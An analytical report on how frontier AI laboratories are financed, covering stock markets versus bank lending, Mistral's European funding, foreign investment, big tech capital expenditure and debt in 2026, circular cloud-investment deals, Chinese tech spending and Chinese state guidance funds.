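A bank that lends the same sum at 10 per cent interest gets $110 million if the project succeeds and $10 million if it fails, or $20 million on average. To break even, the bank would have to demand $910 million from a successful borrower, an interest rate of 810 per cent. Borrowers with the riskiest projects would be the most willing to sign such a contract. Once they had the money, they would also have a reason to take even bigger risks, since the bank would bear most of the loss.

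A research company may have no steady income for years, so even ordinary interest rates are hard for it to pay. It also has little to offer as collateral. Hsu and colleagues point out that much of what research produces is knowledge in employees' heads, which a bank can't seize and sell.

Stock markets may also help by combining investors' differing opinions about a new technology into a share price, which managers can use as a signal. Banks lack this signal, so they may keep lending to projects that are losing money. Other economists whom Hsu and colleagues cite argue that banks close promising projects too early because they dislike risk. Banks can make both mistakes, which makes it harder to predict how more bank lending would affect research.

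### Comparing industries across countries

Hsu and colleagues compared industries within each country, because a comparison between countries such as Switzerland and Poland would also reflect differences in schools, laws and wages. If finance matters, a deep stock market should most help industries that need a lot of outside money.

Each industry's need for outside money was calculated from the accounts of American listed companies. The measure was the share of a company's spending on equipment and research that the cash from its business did not cover. Industries were also rated as more or less high-tech by how fast American companies' research spending had grown.

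To measure innovation, they counted American patents granted to inventors from each country between 1976 and 2006. They expressed each industry's total as a share of the patents that Americans held in that industry, and the average was 5.7 per cent. They also looked at how often later patents cited these ones and at how wide a range of technologies they drew on. Their model, in simplified form, is:

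Innovation in the next year = β₁(stock market depth × industry trait) + β₂(bank credit × industry trait) + controls + country-year effect + industry effect

The industry trait is either the industry's need for outside money or its high-tech rating. The country-year fixed effect removes anything that affects all of a country's industries equally in a given year, such as a recession. The industry fixed effect removes lasting differences between industries. If β₁ is positive, industries with the trait do especially well in countries with deeper stock markets.

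β₁ was positive and β₂ was negative. High-tech industries and industries that needed outside money innovated more where stock markets were deeper, and less where banks lent more.

This doesn't settle whether deep stock markets or innovation came first. Hsu and colleagues quote the economist Joan Robinson's line that "where enterprise leads, finance follows". One successful company can make a whole stock market look deep. In 2000 the phone maker Nokia, which held many patents, accounted for more than half the value of the Helsinki exchange. Comparing market depth with the next year's patents helps only a little, because share prices rise when investors expect a company to invent something. The high-tech rating also oddly made clothing one of the two most high-tech industries, presumably because clothing companies' research budgets grew quickly from almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues also tried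 a different rating, based on how stock markets value research spending.

In *Stock markets, credit markets, and technology-led growth* (2017), Brown and co-authors studied growth instead of patents in 38 countries. They found that high-tech industries grew faster where stock markets were better developed, mainly because productivity rose and more new companies appeared. Credit helped industries that needed outside money for buildings and machines, but it made no difference to the most innovative ones. Hsu and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about lenders.

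The findings on credit change again when bonds and bank loans are measured separately. In the Asian Development Bank's *Financial Architecture and Innovation*, which covers 47 economies from 1997 to 2016, deeper bond and stock markets were both associated with more and better patents. Bank lending had no clear effect on the number of patents and was associated with lower patent quality. Small companies innovated more only where stock markets were deeper, while deeper bond markets seemed to help large companies and hold small ones back. Some older evidence favours banks. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that American companies produced fewer and weaker patents when their banks got into trouble during the Great Depression.

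Stock markets do well in all three international comparisons, but going public may not suit every innovative company. Hsu and colleagues also cite Bernstein's finding that the quality of American companies' innovation fell after they went public. They believe the decline would be smaller in countries whose stock markets are less developed than America's.

None of these studies measures AI laboratories directly. The patent study covers only manufacturing, stops in 2006 and leaves out China for lack of data. AI laboratories often keep their best training methods secret instead of patenting them. Patent counts also weight a small improvement to a machine tool the same as a major invention, and even citation counts don't measure how much money a company risked. The studies make it plausible that countries with deep stock markets do more risky research, but they can't show that such countries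 build larger AI models.

AI laboratories also need far more equipment than typical research companies, and lenders can accept that equipment as security. The pattern that Brown and co-authors found would therefore suggest that shareholders pay for the research and lenders help pay for the buildings. A country where investors are cautious but banks lend readily might find it easier to finance data centres than a laboratory to use them.

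### Europe's savings and Mistral's money

Households in the European Union saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States, according to *The future of European competitiveness*, Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission. But EU pension assets were worth only 32 per cent of GDP, compared with 142 per cent in the United States. Many European countries pay current pensions from current contributions, so they don't build up large funds to invest. Draghi put the EU's share of the money that venture funds raise worldwide at 5 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the United States.

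In 2025 the European Commission proposed a Savings and Investments Union to move more of Europe's savings into companies. The plans include investment accounts for households, larger workplace pensions, lighter capital rules for insurers that hold shares long term, and more unified supervision of Europe's exchanges. Most of these changes will take years, and pension savings take decades to grow.

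The Scaleup Europe Fund is a faster measure. The Commission set up the fund, worth roughly €5 billion, so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Its investors include the Commission, the Danish company Novo Holdings and the Spanish bank Santander (Cornelißen 2026, *Mistral*). But the fund has to serve many companies, and it is not much bigger than the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing in a single quarter. The EU also plans large publicly supported computing centres.

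Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, is Europe's best-known AI laboratory. American venture firms led its first three rounds, which raised about €1.1 billion by the middle of 2024. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion round in September 2025 that valued the company at €11.7 billion. A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The South Korean manufacturer Samsung led that round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund as one of two co-leaders. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company, though Anthropic's November share sale was more than 30 times as large.

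Mistral used far less computing than its American rivals to train its newest model, Large 4. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model was trained on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), rounds this to 4,000 and puts the training time at about two months. If each chip did the work of three H100s, the cluster would equal about 12,000 H100s. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of Google DeepMind's total computing at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1 million H100s.

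The training run was cheap. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each chip, two months would cost about $23 million, not counting earlier experiments. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, so a two-month run must have begun before the company announced its €3 billion round on 8 September. The Taiwanese report calls the model the first milestone of that round, but the effect of the new money on Mistral's models will probably appear later.

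Mistral's Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, according to independent tests covered by Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The preview scored below open-weight models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. After three more weeks of training, its score on a test of coding agents rose from 28 to 41 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. That matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent.

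### Whether money or customers shaped Mistral

Mistral now concentrates on large companies and governments that want to run AI on computers they control. One explanation is that it couldn't afford to compete with OpenAI. The French article *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* says Mistral fell behind because it lacked computing power and funding, and then grew by selling independence from foreign suppliers. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) presents the change as a vital response to rivals that were better funded and often more advanced.

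Customers have also given Mistral good reasons to go in this direction. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone for nearly three weeks. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask above all for "business continuity". Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a bank has installed on its own machines.

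Selling to businesses doesn't necessarily mean a lab is short of money. Anthropic also earns much of its revenue from businesses, and it has more cash than almost any other lab. A lack of money doesn't easily explain why Mistral trails Z.ai either. Z.ai spent only $183 million on research and training compute in the first half of 2025, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion that September. The comparison is rough because Z.ai has raised more money since then, but skill, experience and research choices probably matter too.

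Mistral's use of new money is a better test of whether scarce funding had held back its research. The company says its latest round will "significantly expand" its frontier research, and also pay for infrastructure and commercial growth. If only its customers had shaped its strategy, most of the money should go into sales and services. *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports its chief executive as saying that Large 4 used much more computing than earlier models and that Mistral is only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants. This suggests that scarce funding did hold back its research. Mistral has kept its enterprise business since getting more money, so funding seems to explain the size of its models better than it explains its choice of customers.

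The two causes are hard to separate because some of Mistral's investors are also its customers. ASML led the 2025 round and uses Mistral's models. A manufacturer that wants reliable AI for its factories may be a patient investor, but it has less reason than a venture fund to support a large gamble on beating OpenAI.

Large 4 was Mistral's attempt to approach the best models rather than a bet on frontier scaling. Mistral may make that bet later, but the gap is hard to close. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) states that frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Mistral's latest funding round was 1.8 times the size of the previous one. If its research budget grows at that rate, it will fall further behind even while raising record sums.

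Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can realistically control where models run and what happens to their data, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Mensch rejects the idea that Europe should settle for this. He warned that it would be left with "leftovers" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*), and the head of the German translation company DeepL agreed that Europe needs its own models. The June shutdown strengthens their case for a European supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier has to be the best in the world, since many customers could keep working with a model that is somewhat behind.

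### When the money comes from abroad

A laboratory can use another country's capital markets. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and its early investors included the American fund Founders Fund, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first round. DeepMind had no major product and faced years of expensive research. Google bought it for a reported £400 million in January 2014.

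The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's profits and data centres, and its researchers stayed in London. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Britain got frontier research without paying for it, but Google now decided how much the laboratory could spend and what it should work on. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own AI team in California.

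In other cases, foreign investors put money into American laboratories. Gulf and Singaporean state funds own part of Anthropic, and OpenAI has turned to SoftBank and Emirati investors. American capital markets are therefore deep partly because the country's laboratories and exchanges attract foreign savings.

Loans can also fund risky AI research indirectly, which complicates the contrast between shares and loans. SoftBank is based in Japan, which had the most bank credit relative to output of any country that Hsu and colleagues studied. The company has borrowed heavily, partly against shares it already owned, to buy its stake in OpenAI. Its lenders have a claim on SoftBank and its assets, so their repayment doesn't depend directly on OpenAI's research.

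The table compares what each kind of deal moved across a border.

| | Ownership | Computing | Staff | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind | All of it, to the United States | Shifted to Google's data centres | Stayed in London | Passed to Google |
| Gulf, Singaporean and Japanese investors buy shares in Anthropic and OpenAI | A part, to the investors' countries | Stayed mostly in the United States | Stayed mostly in the United States | Stayed with the laboratories |
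| Samsung leads Mistral's 2026 round | A part, to South Korea | Stayed in Europe, on American chips | Stayed mostly in France | Stayed with Mistral; the whole round bought about 14 per cent of its shares |

Investors can bargain for more than shares. OpenAI has agreed to put some of its computing in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company and a founding partner of the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. This gives the Emirates domestic data centres, although American export rules still affect which chips go into them.

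Owning part of an AI laboratory doesn't guarantee access to its models either. When Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026, users in Qatar lost access even though Qatar's sovereign fund owned part of the company. The American government could impose its order because Anthropic is an American company, regardless of who its shareholders are.

A laboratory in a country with a shallow capital market can still raise money abroad. But foreign investors can leave, as many have left China, so relying on them adds to a company's financing risk. A government may also block a foreign purchase. If the only buyer able to fund a laboratory is a foreign company that wants to own all of it, the country may lose the power to decide what its researchers build, even if they stay.

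Access to foreign money also weakens the claim that Europe's shallow markets alone kept Mistral small. American investors backed it from its first round and could have offered far more if they had expected it to beat OpenAI. Mistral also has a reason to limit how much American money it takes, because customers who want to be independent of the United States might object to an American owner. This could soon complicate the company's plan to list on a stock exchange, which 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) reports. New York would give it the most potential buyers for its shares, while Paris would better suit its appeal to those customers.

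## Funding from the profits and debt of large technology companies

A laboratory inside a profitable company does not need new investors every year or two. The figures in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) imply that Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, took in about $180 billion in cash from its businesses in the twelve months to September 2026. That is nine times a research bill of $20 billion a year. An outside investor would have to set aside about $200 billion to guarantee the same spending through any funding freeze.

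Steady profits let a company fund a project through bad years, whether or not the project merits the money. Advertisers spend less in a recession, but Alphabet could lose half its cash flow and still pay for its AI research if its managers cut other spending first. Meta made a similar choice in 2022, when it lost $13.7 billion on virtual reality even as its share price fell by almost two thirds. Virtual reality headsets have still not replaced the smartphone. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't overrule him.

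### Why managers protect existing products

Profits from an existing product also reduce a company's incentive to replace it. Suppose a search engine earns $100 billion a year from advertising, and an AI assistant would earn $120 billion a year but take all the search engine's users. A new company would gain $120 billion a year by launching the assistant, while the search engine's owner would gain only $20 billion. Economists call the owner's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

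Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot but had not offered it to the general public. The replacement effect may be one reason, but Google also had a reputation for accuracy to protect, and early chatbots often made things up.

The incentive reverses once a rival has launched. If users will leave the search engine anyway, its owner must choose between $120 billion and nothing. Alphabet's search revenue still grew by 12 per cent, to $63.4 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI had helped produce the fastest growth in searches for five years, according to a Chinese analysis, 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Managers who want to defend search now have a reason to pay for better models, though they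 may steer those models toward whatever suits search.

### Capital expenditure in 2026

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on these assets between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The table's last column compares each company's capital expenditure with its operating cash flow, the cash its businesses bring in before it buys equipment.

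| | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Company forecast for the year | Spending as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | about $220bn | 125% (over twelve months) |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195bn to $205bn | 121% |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $170bn | below 100% |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $135bn to $145bn | 106% |

The forecasts add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft's forecast probably covers its financial year to June 2027, so the total mixes two periods. Spending has risen very fast. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its 2026 figure also includes robots and satellites.

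Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital expenditure. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive.

A company can report a large profit while its cash runs down. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter but spent $9.1 billion more cash than its businesses brought in. Accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, about six years at Alphabet, so a purchase reduces cash at once but reduces profit gradually. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on such purchases in the quarter and deducted $8.4 billion of such costs from its profit, so most of the spending will reduce profits in later years. A European fine and a growing stock of AI chips that Google intends to sell, both unusual items, also used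 up cash that quarter.

Alphabet could order less equipment in a downturn, but it has already ordered a great deal. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, equal to about five years of its current operating cash flow, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. The company could still fund a research laboratory from its profits in a bad year, but it would find it much harder to fund the whole construction programme that way.

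### Computing for customers and computing for the company's own models

The spending totals are a poor measure of how much companies are betting on frontier scaling, because much of the equipment serves paying customers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65 per cent, of the company's capital expenditure for the quarter. AWS rents out computing and sells access to other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai. Amazon (2026) reported that the division made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion.

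Microsoft's Azure cloud business took in $33.2 billion in the quarter, up 48 per cent, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). About 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment such as chips; a year earlier, the share was half. This suggests Microsoft is prioritising equipment that can earn revenue soon.

Alphabet's $51.4 billion covers both the computing Google rents to outside AI laboratories and the training of its own Gemini models. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, so renters clearly pay for a large part of the equipment. It is much less clear how the rest divides between Gemini, search and other products.

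Of the four companies, Meta comes closest to building for itself. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue. Meta trains its own Muse models, but it also has an applied deployment of AI, which chooses the posts and advertisements people see. Muse is so expensive to run that Meta is counting on improving its cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year.

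A laboratory such as Anthropic can still make a frontier scaling bet with rented chips by using them to train its next model. The laboratory chooses the experiment and bears the loss if the model disappoints. The cloud company risks building computing capacity that the laboratory then cannot pay for. If the laboratory leaves, the cloud company can rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own research.

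### The turn to outside money

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for almost everything themselves. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold only $20.1 billion of bonds in 2024. Their bond sales rose to $93.3 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. By then the five companies accounted for 11 per cent of all new American bonds from borrowers with good credit, up from 2 per cent in 2024.

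The table lists some of the money they raised or arranged between July and early November 2026. Most of the figures come from Rijo and a Russian news report by ServerNews, *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026).

| | Outside money |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $25bn of bonds; a credit line of up to about $80bn for equipment, available from early 2027 to autumn 2028 |
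| Alphabet | $28.7bn of bonds and $12.4bn of new shares in the third quarter; a further €6bn of bonds |
| Microsoft | $25bn of bonds |
| Oracle | $10bn of new shares and $10bn of bonds |
| Meta | Partners' money for data centres in Louisiana and Texas |

Microsoft had the least need to borrow. It paid its shareholders $10.2 billion in the same quarter, so it could have funded part of its construction by paying them less. Alphabet has stopped returning money to shareholders through share buybacks and now sells new shares.

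Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities when it reported its results, but it is preparing to raise more. It is creating a new class of shares that it can sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta said in a filing that it may need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises*).

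Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas show how a company can use outside money without borrowing it directly. The two projects are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta has agreed to invest 20 per cent, or about $8 billion, and its partners must provide the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

In deals of this kind, a separate company, often called a special-purpose vehicle, owns the building and borrows to pay for it. Its debt may not appear on the technology company's balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. Lenders accept the arrangement because they expect the technology company, a rich tenant, to pay its rent. Sometimes the tenant also promises to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends.

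Mark Habib of the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings warned in October that the largest American technology companies may have more AI debt than outsiders can see. They sometimes guarantee a developer's project or back a smaller AI company, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Habib had no estimate of the hidden amount. S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

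On 30 October, S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, which means it may later lower the company's rating. It kept the rating at AA-, still a very strong grade (EconoTimes, *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative*, 2026). In *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*, an Israeli newspaper analysis, פדובה (2026) reports that S&P expects Meta to spend $71 billion more cash in 2027 than it brings in. That would use up most of its current reserve.

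The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that trouble in one part of the financial system could spread more easily to another. It expects large technology companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

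The Bank also estimated these companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as debt. Only part of the total is therefore borrowing, and a company that keeps a promise to buy chips also receives the chips. ServerNews puts the actual debts of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $1.64 trillion, well above what their accounts show.

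### What lenders need to see, and when

The largest companies can easily pay the interest on their debt. Microsoft's new bonds carry rates between 4.85 and 6.35 per cent, so borrowing $25 billion will cost it at most $1.6 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its operating income. A smaller company can afford much less interest and may have to pay a higher rate. ServerNews reports that the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has jumped from 9.67 to 15 per cent. Investors demand a higher yield when they think a borrower is riskier, so CoreWeave would probably have to offer a similar rate to borrow more. Good credit gives the largest companies a further advantage, because they can help a smaller partner borrow on better terms by guaranteeing its debts.

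Debt affects large technology companies mostly by changing whom their managers have to satisfy. A company that funds research from profit can tell its shareholders to wait for returns. Once it needs to sell bonds every few months, it must also show lenders that it can repay them on time, and a signed customer contract is better evidence of that than a promising experiment.

Investors are already looking toward 2028. S&P's forecasts generally assume that revenue will grow faster that year and capital expenditure more slowly. Amazon's credit line closes to new borrowing in the autumn of that year, and Meta begins paying rent in Texas. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors he expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annual revenue from about $184 billion now to roughly $360 billion.

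Shareholders can also make outside money more expensive by driving down the share price. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 per cent after its October results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026), so it would have to sell about 14 per cent more shares to raise the same sum. Meta's shares fell 7 per cent after its results. Neither company announced a spending cut, and both expected spending to stay high, so this pressure has been weak so far.

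### How an investment returns as revenue

Cloud companies also fund frontier research by investing in laboratories that rent computers from them. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory then spends all $10 billion renting computing from the cloud company. The cloud company spends $6 billion on the chips, power and staff to provide that computing.

The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of operating profit from the laboratory. In cash, it has paid out $16 billion and received $10 billion, so its shares in the laboratory have effectively cost it $6 billion. If another investor later pays a higher price for the laboratory's shares, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake. If the laboratory fails, the cloud company loses both its stake and a customer, and may be left with an empty data centre.

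Microsoft's investment in OpenAI follows this pattern. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft more for services than Microsoft had invested in it between 2019 and 2023. Microsoft must also include a share of OpenAI's results in its own. The company's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that this lowered net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but raised it by $0.2 billion a year later.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 exceeded its revenue by $4.1 billion, so at least that much must have come from investors or borrowing. The true amount was higher, because OpenAI had other bills. Microsoft cannot have supplied all of this money, since OpenAI also raised funds from SoftBank and many others, and some of those funds went to Microsoft as payment for computing.

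Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google is also a large investor. Both companies rent computing to Anthropic and supply it with chips they designed, so Anthropic's growth gives them revenue and helps them develop an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google benefits even though Anthropic's Claude competes with its own Gemini.

These stakes can greatly affect reported profits. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, equal to more than half of its operating profit. A year later, Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX fell in value and reduced its profit, according to 정 (2026), *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*.

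Critics call such deals circular because suppliers pay their customers to buy from them and then count the purchases as growth. In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent money to their customers, many of which then went bankrupt. ServerNews reports a recent AI deal that looks even more like Lucent's, in which the chip company Broadcom lent Anthropic $42 billion, partly to buy Broadcom's chips.

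Cloud executives reply that AI revenue also comes from customers their companies don't fund. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. Large American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier. The head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, described extraordinary demand from financial firms and other businesses, but he also included AI laboratories, whose money may have come from cloud companies.

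Anthropic's accounts are better evidence than these statements. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its spending on computing, so it could have covered all of that spending with its customers' money. The charge of circularity is much weaker for Anthropic in 2026 than for OpenAI in 2025. Some of Anthropic's customers are startups that rely on venture capital, but the demand does not depend on cash from Amazon and Google.

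The charge is harder to answer for future sales. AWS has $578 billion of undelivered orders, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's investor call. Microsoft reports $677 billion of similar commercial contracts. A large part of these orders probably comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, given the size of Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's spending plans. Lenders who finance a data centre because it has a signed contract may therefore be relying on the laboratory's next few funding rounds or years of growth.

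These deals shape the companies' development paths as much as spending on their own laboratories does. Jassy expects six to eight leading models of similar quality in two or three years, and Amazon plans to sell access to many of them. Amazon can pay for frontier research without choosing a single winner, and its own managers don't have to back the research that succeeds.

### Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

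China's large technology companies spend much less than America's. The investment manager Capital Group estimates that large American technology companies will raise their capital expenditure from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, and their Chinese counterparts from $57 billion to $118 billion. In Lee's (2026) comparison, *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, the American companies will spend 6.7 times as much as the Chinese ones in 2026, down from 7.5 times in 2025, but the gap in dollars will grow from $368 billion to $673 billion. American private investment, which mostly goes to young companies, was 23 times China's in 2025.

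Alibaba, which runs online shops and China's largest cloud business, spent 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion) between April and June 2026. That was 75 per cent more than a year earlier, and more than Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined had spent in the previous quarter. Its net profit fell by 75 per cent. Alibaba then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI development, enough to cover roughly one more quarter of spending at the same rate.

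Baidu, best known for its search engine, has even less room to spend. Its revenue fell by 4 per cent in the second quarter, and its net profit was 2.3 billion yuan (about $340 million), less than Microsoft currently earns in a day.

A failed model is more dangerous to a company with smaller profits. A $10 billion loss would take about five weeks' profit from a company earning $100 billion a year, but two years' profit from one earning $5 billion. The less profitable company's lenders and shareholders would probably force it to change course long before a second attempt.

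Lee attributes the weaker profits partly to China's cloud market. Chinese companies compete hard on the price of AI models, and few people pay for chatbots. The largest Chinese companies earn 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent a new data centre to customers worldwide. Demand is strongest abroad, where InnoLight, a Chinese maker of optical parts for data centres, earned nearly 95 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

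This explanation does not fit Tencent as well, because its games and its messaging app, WeChat, are very profitable. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is harder to judge because it is privately owned and does not publish quarterly accounts. American export controls also limit how many advanced chips any of the four can buy. A Chinese company with Microsoft's profits might still be unable to match Microsoft's computing power, so low capital expenditure alone does not show that a company is short of money.

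### Apple's decision not to build

Apple had enough money to bet on scaling up frontier AI models but chose not to. In its financial year to September 2025, its operations brought in about $111 billion in cash. It spent about $13 billion on property and equipment and about $91 billion on share buybacks. Apple trains AI models, many of them small enough to run on a phone, but in January 2026 it announced that it would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini.

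Apple has less reason than Google or Amazon to risk building a huge cluster to train its own model. It earns most of its money from devices and the services that run on them, and it doesn't have a large cloud business that could rent out unneeded chips, so it would have few other uses for the equipment if the model disappointed. As long as several companies sell good models, Apple can also buy one for far less than it would spend competing with them.

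That choice leaves Apple dependent on a competitor for an important part of its products, because Google makes the Android software that runs most rival phones. Apple could switch to another laboratory. It could also start spending heavily later, but it would then need chips, data centres and experienced researchers that its rivals have spent years acquiring.

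## State-directed finance

A government can pay for AI work that no investor expects to profit from. It has four ways to do this: grants, state equity, procurement and infrastructure. Reports on "state AI spending" often add them together. Procurement means buying a finished product, such as software for a police force. Infrastructure here means data centres and other facilities that the state builds for companies and researchers to use.

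Different methods of state finance favour different kinds of AI work. A grant can support research that has no customer. Procurement rewards a company for something that already works, so it mostly supports applied deployment. A public data centre makes computing cheaper, but a laboratory that uses it still has to pay its staff and survive its failures. State equity can support either research or deployment, depending on the terms.

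In China, equity seems to be the largest of the four, though the figures are old and rough. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year and cite an estimate of up to $10 billion for public spending on AI research in 2018. They also traced $184 billion that government funds invested in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the annual amount grew steadily from 2015.

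### One yuan's path from Beijing to a company

Most of this equity passes through government guidance funds. Investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to them by the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. About a sixth of that was for infrastructure partnerships. The other funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan towards a target of 10.39 trillion. Some of the promised money may never have reached a company.

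Three national programmes matter most for AI in China. The "Big Fund" invests in chips and raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024. The National AI Industry Investment Fund began in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for young companies in fields from computing to self-driving cars. A national venture capital guidance fund followed in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of central government money.

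The finance ministry puts money into this last fund, a national one, which passes it to three regional funds covering the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong (Xinhua, *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation*, 2025). The regional funds invest in sub-funds, usually run by private venture firms, and the sub-funds buy shares in companies. For each yuan it puts in, the government hopes to attract about ten along the way from local governments, state companies, banks and private investors, who have their own deadlines.

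| Stage | Who decides | What they need | How long they can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund | Central ministries | Progress in chips, AI, biotechnology and other priorities | 20 years |
| Regional fund and local investors | Officials and managers of state companies | Visible local results, and no embarrassing losses | Three to five years, with annual reviews |
| Sub-fund | A private venture firm | Cash to return to its own investors | The life of the fund, usually shorter than in the West |
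| Company | Its founders | A stock market listing before the contract's deadline | Whatever the contract allows |

At the highest level, the state intends to be a patient investor. An official quoted by iChongqing, a Chinese news site, compared building an innovative company to a marathon and said that at least 70 per cent of the fund's capital would go to very young companies.

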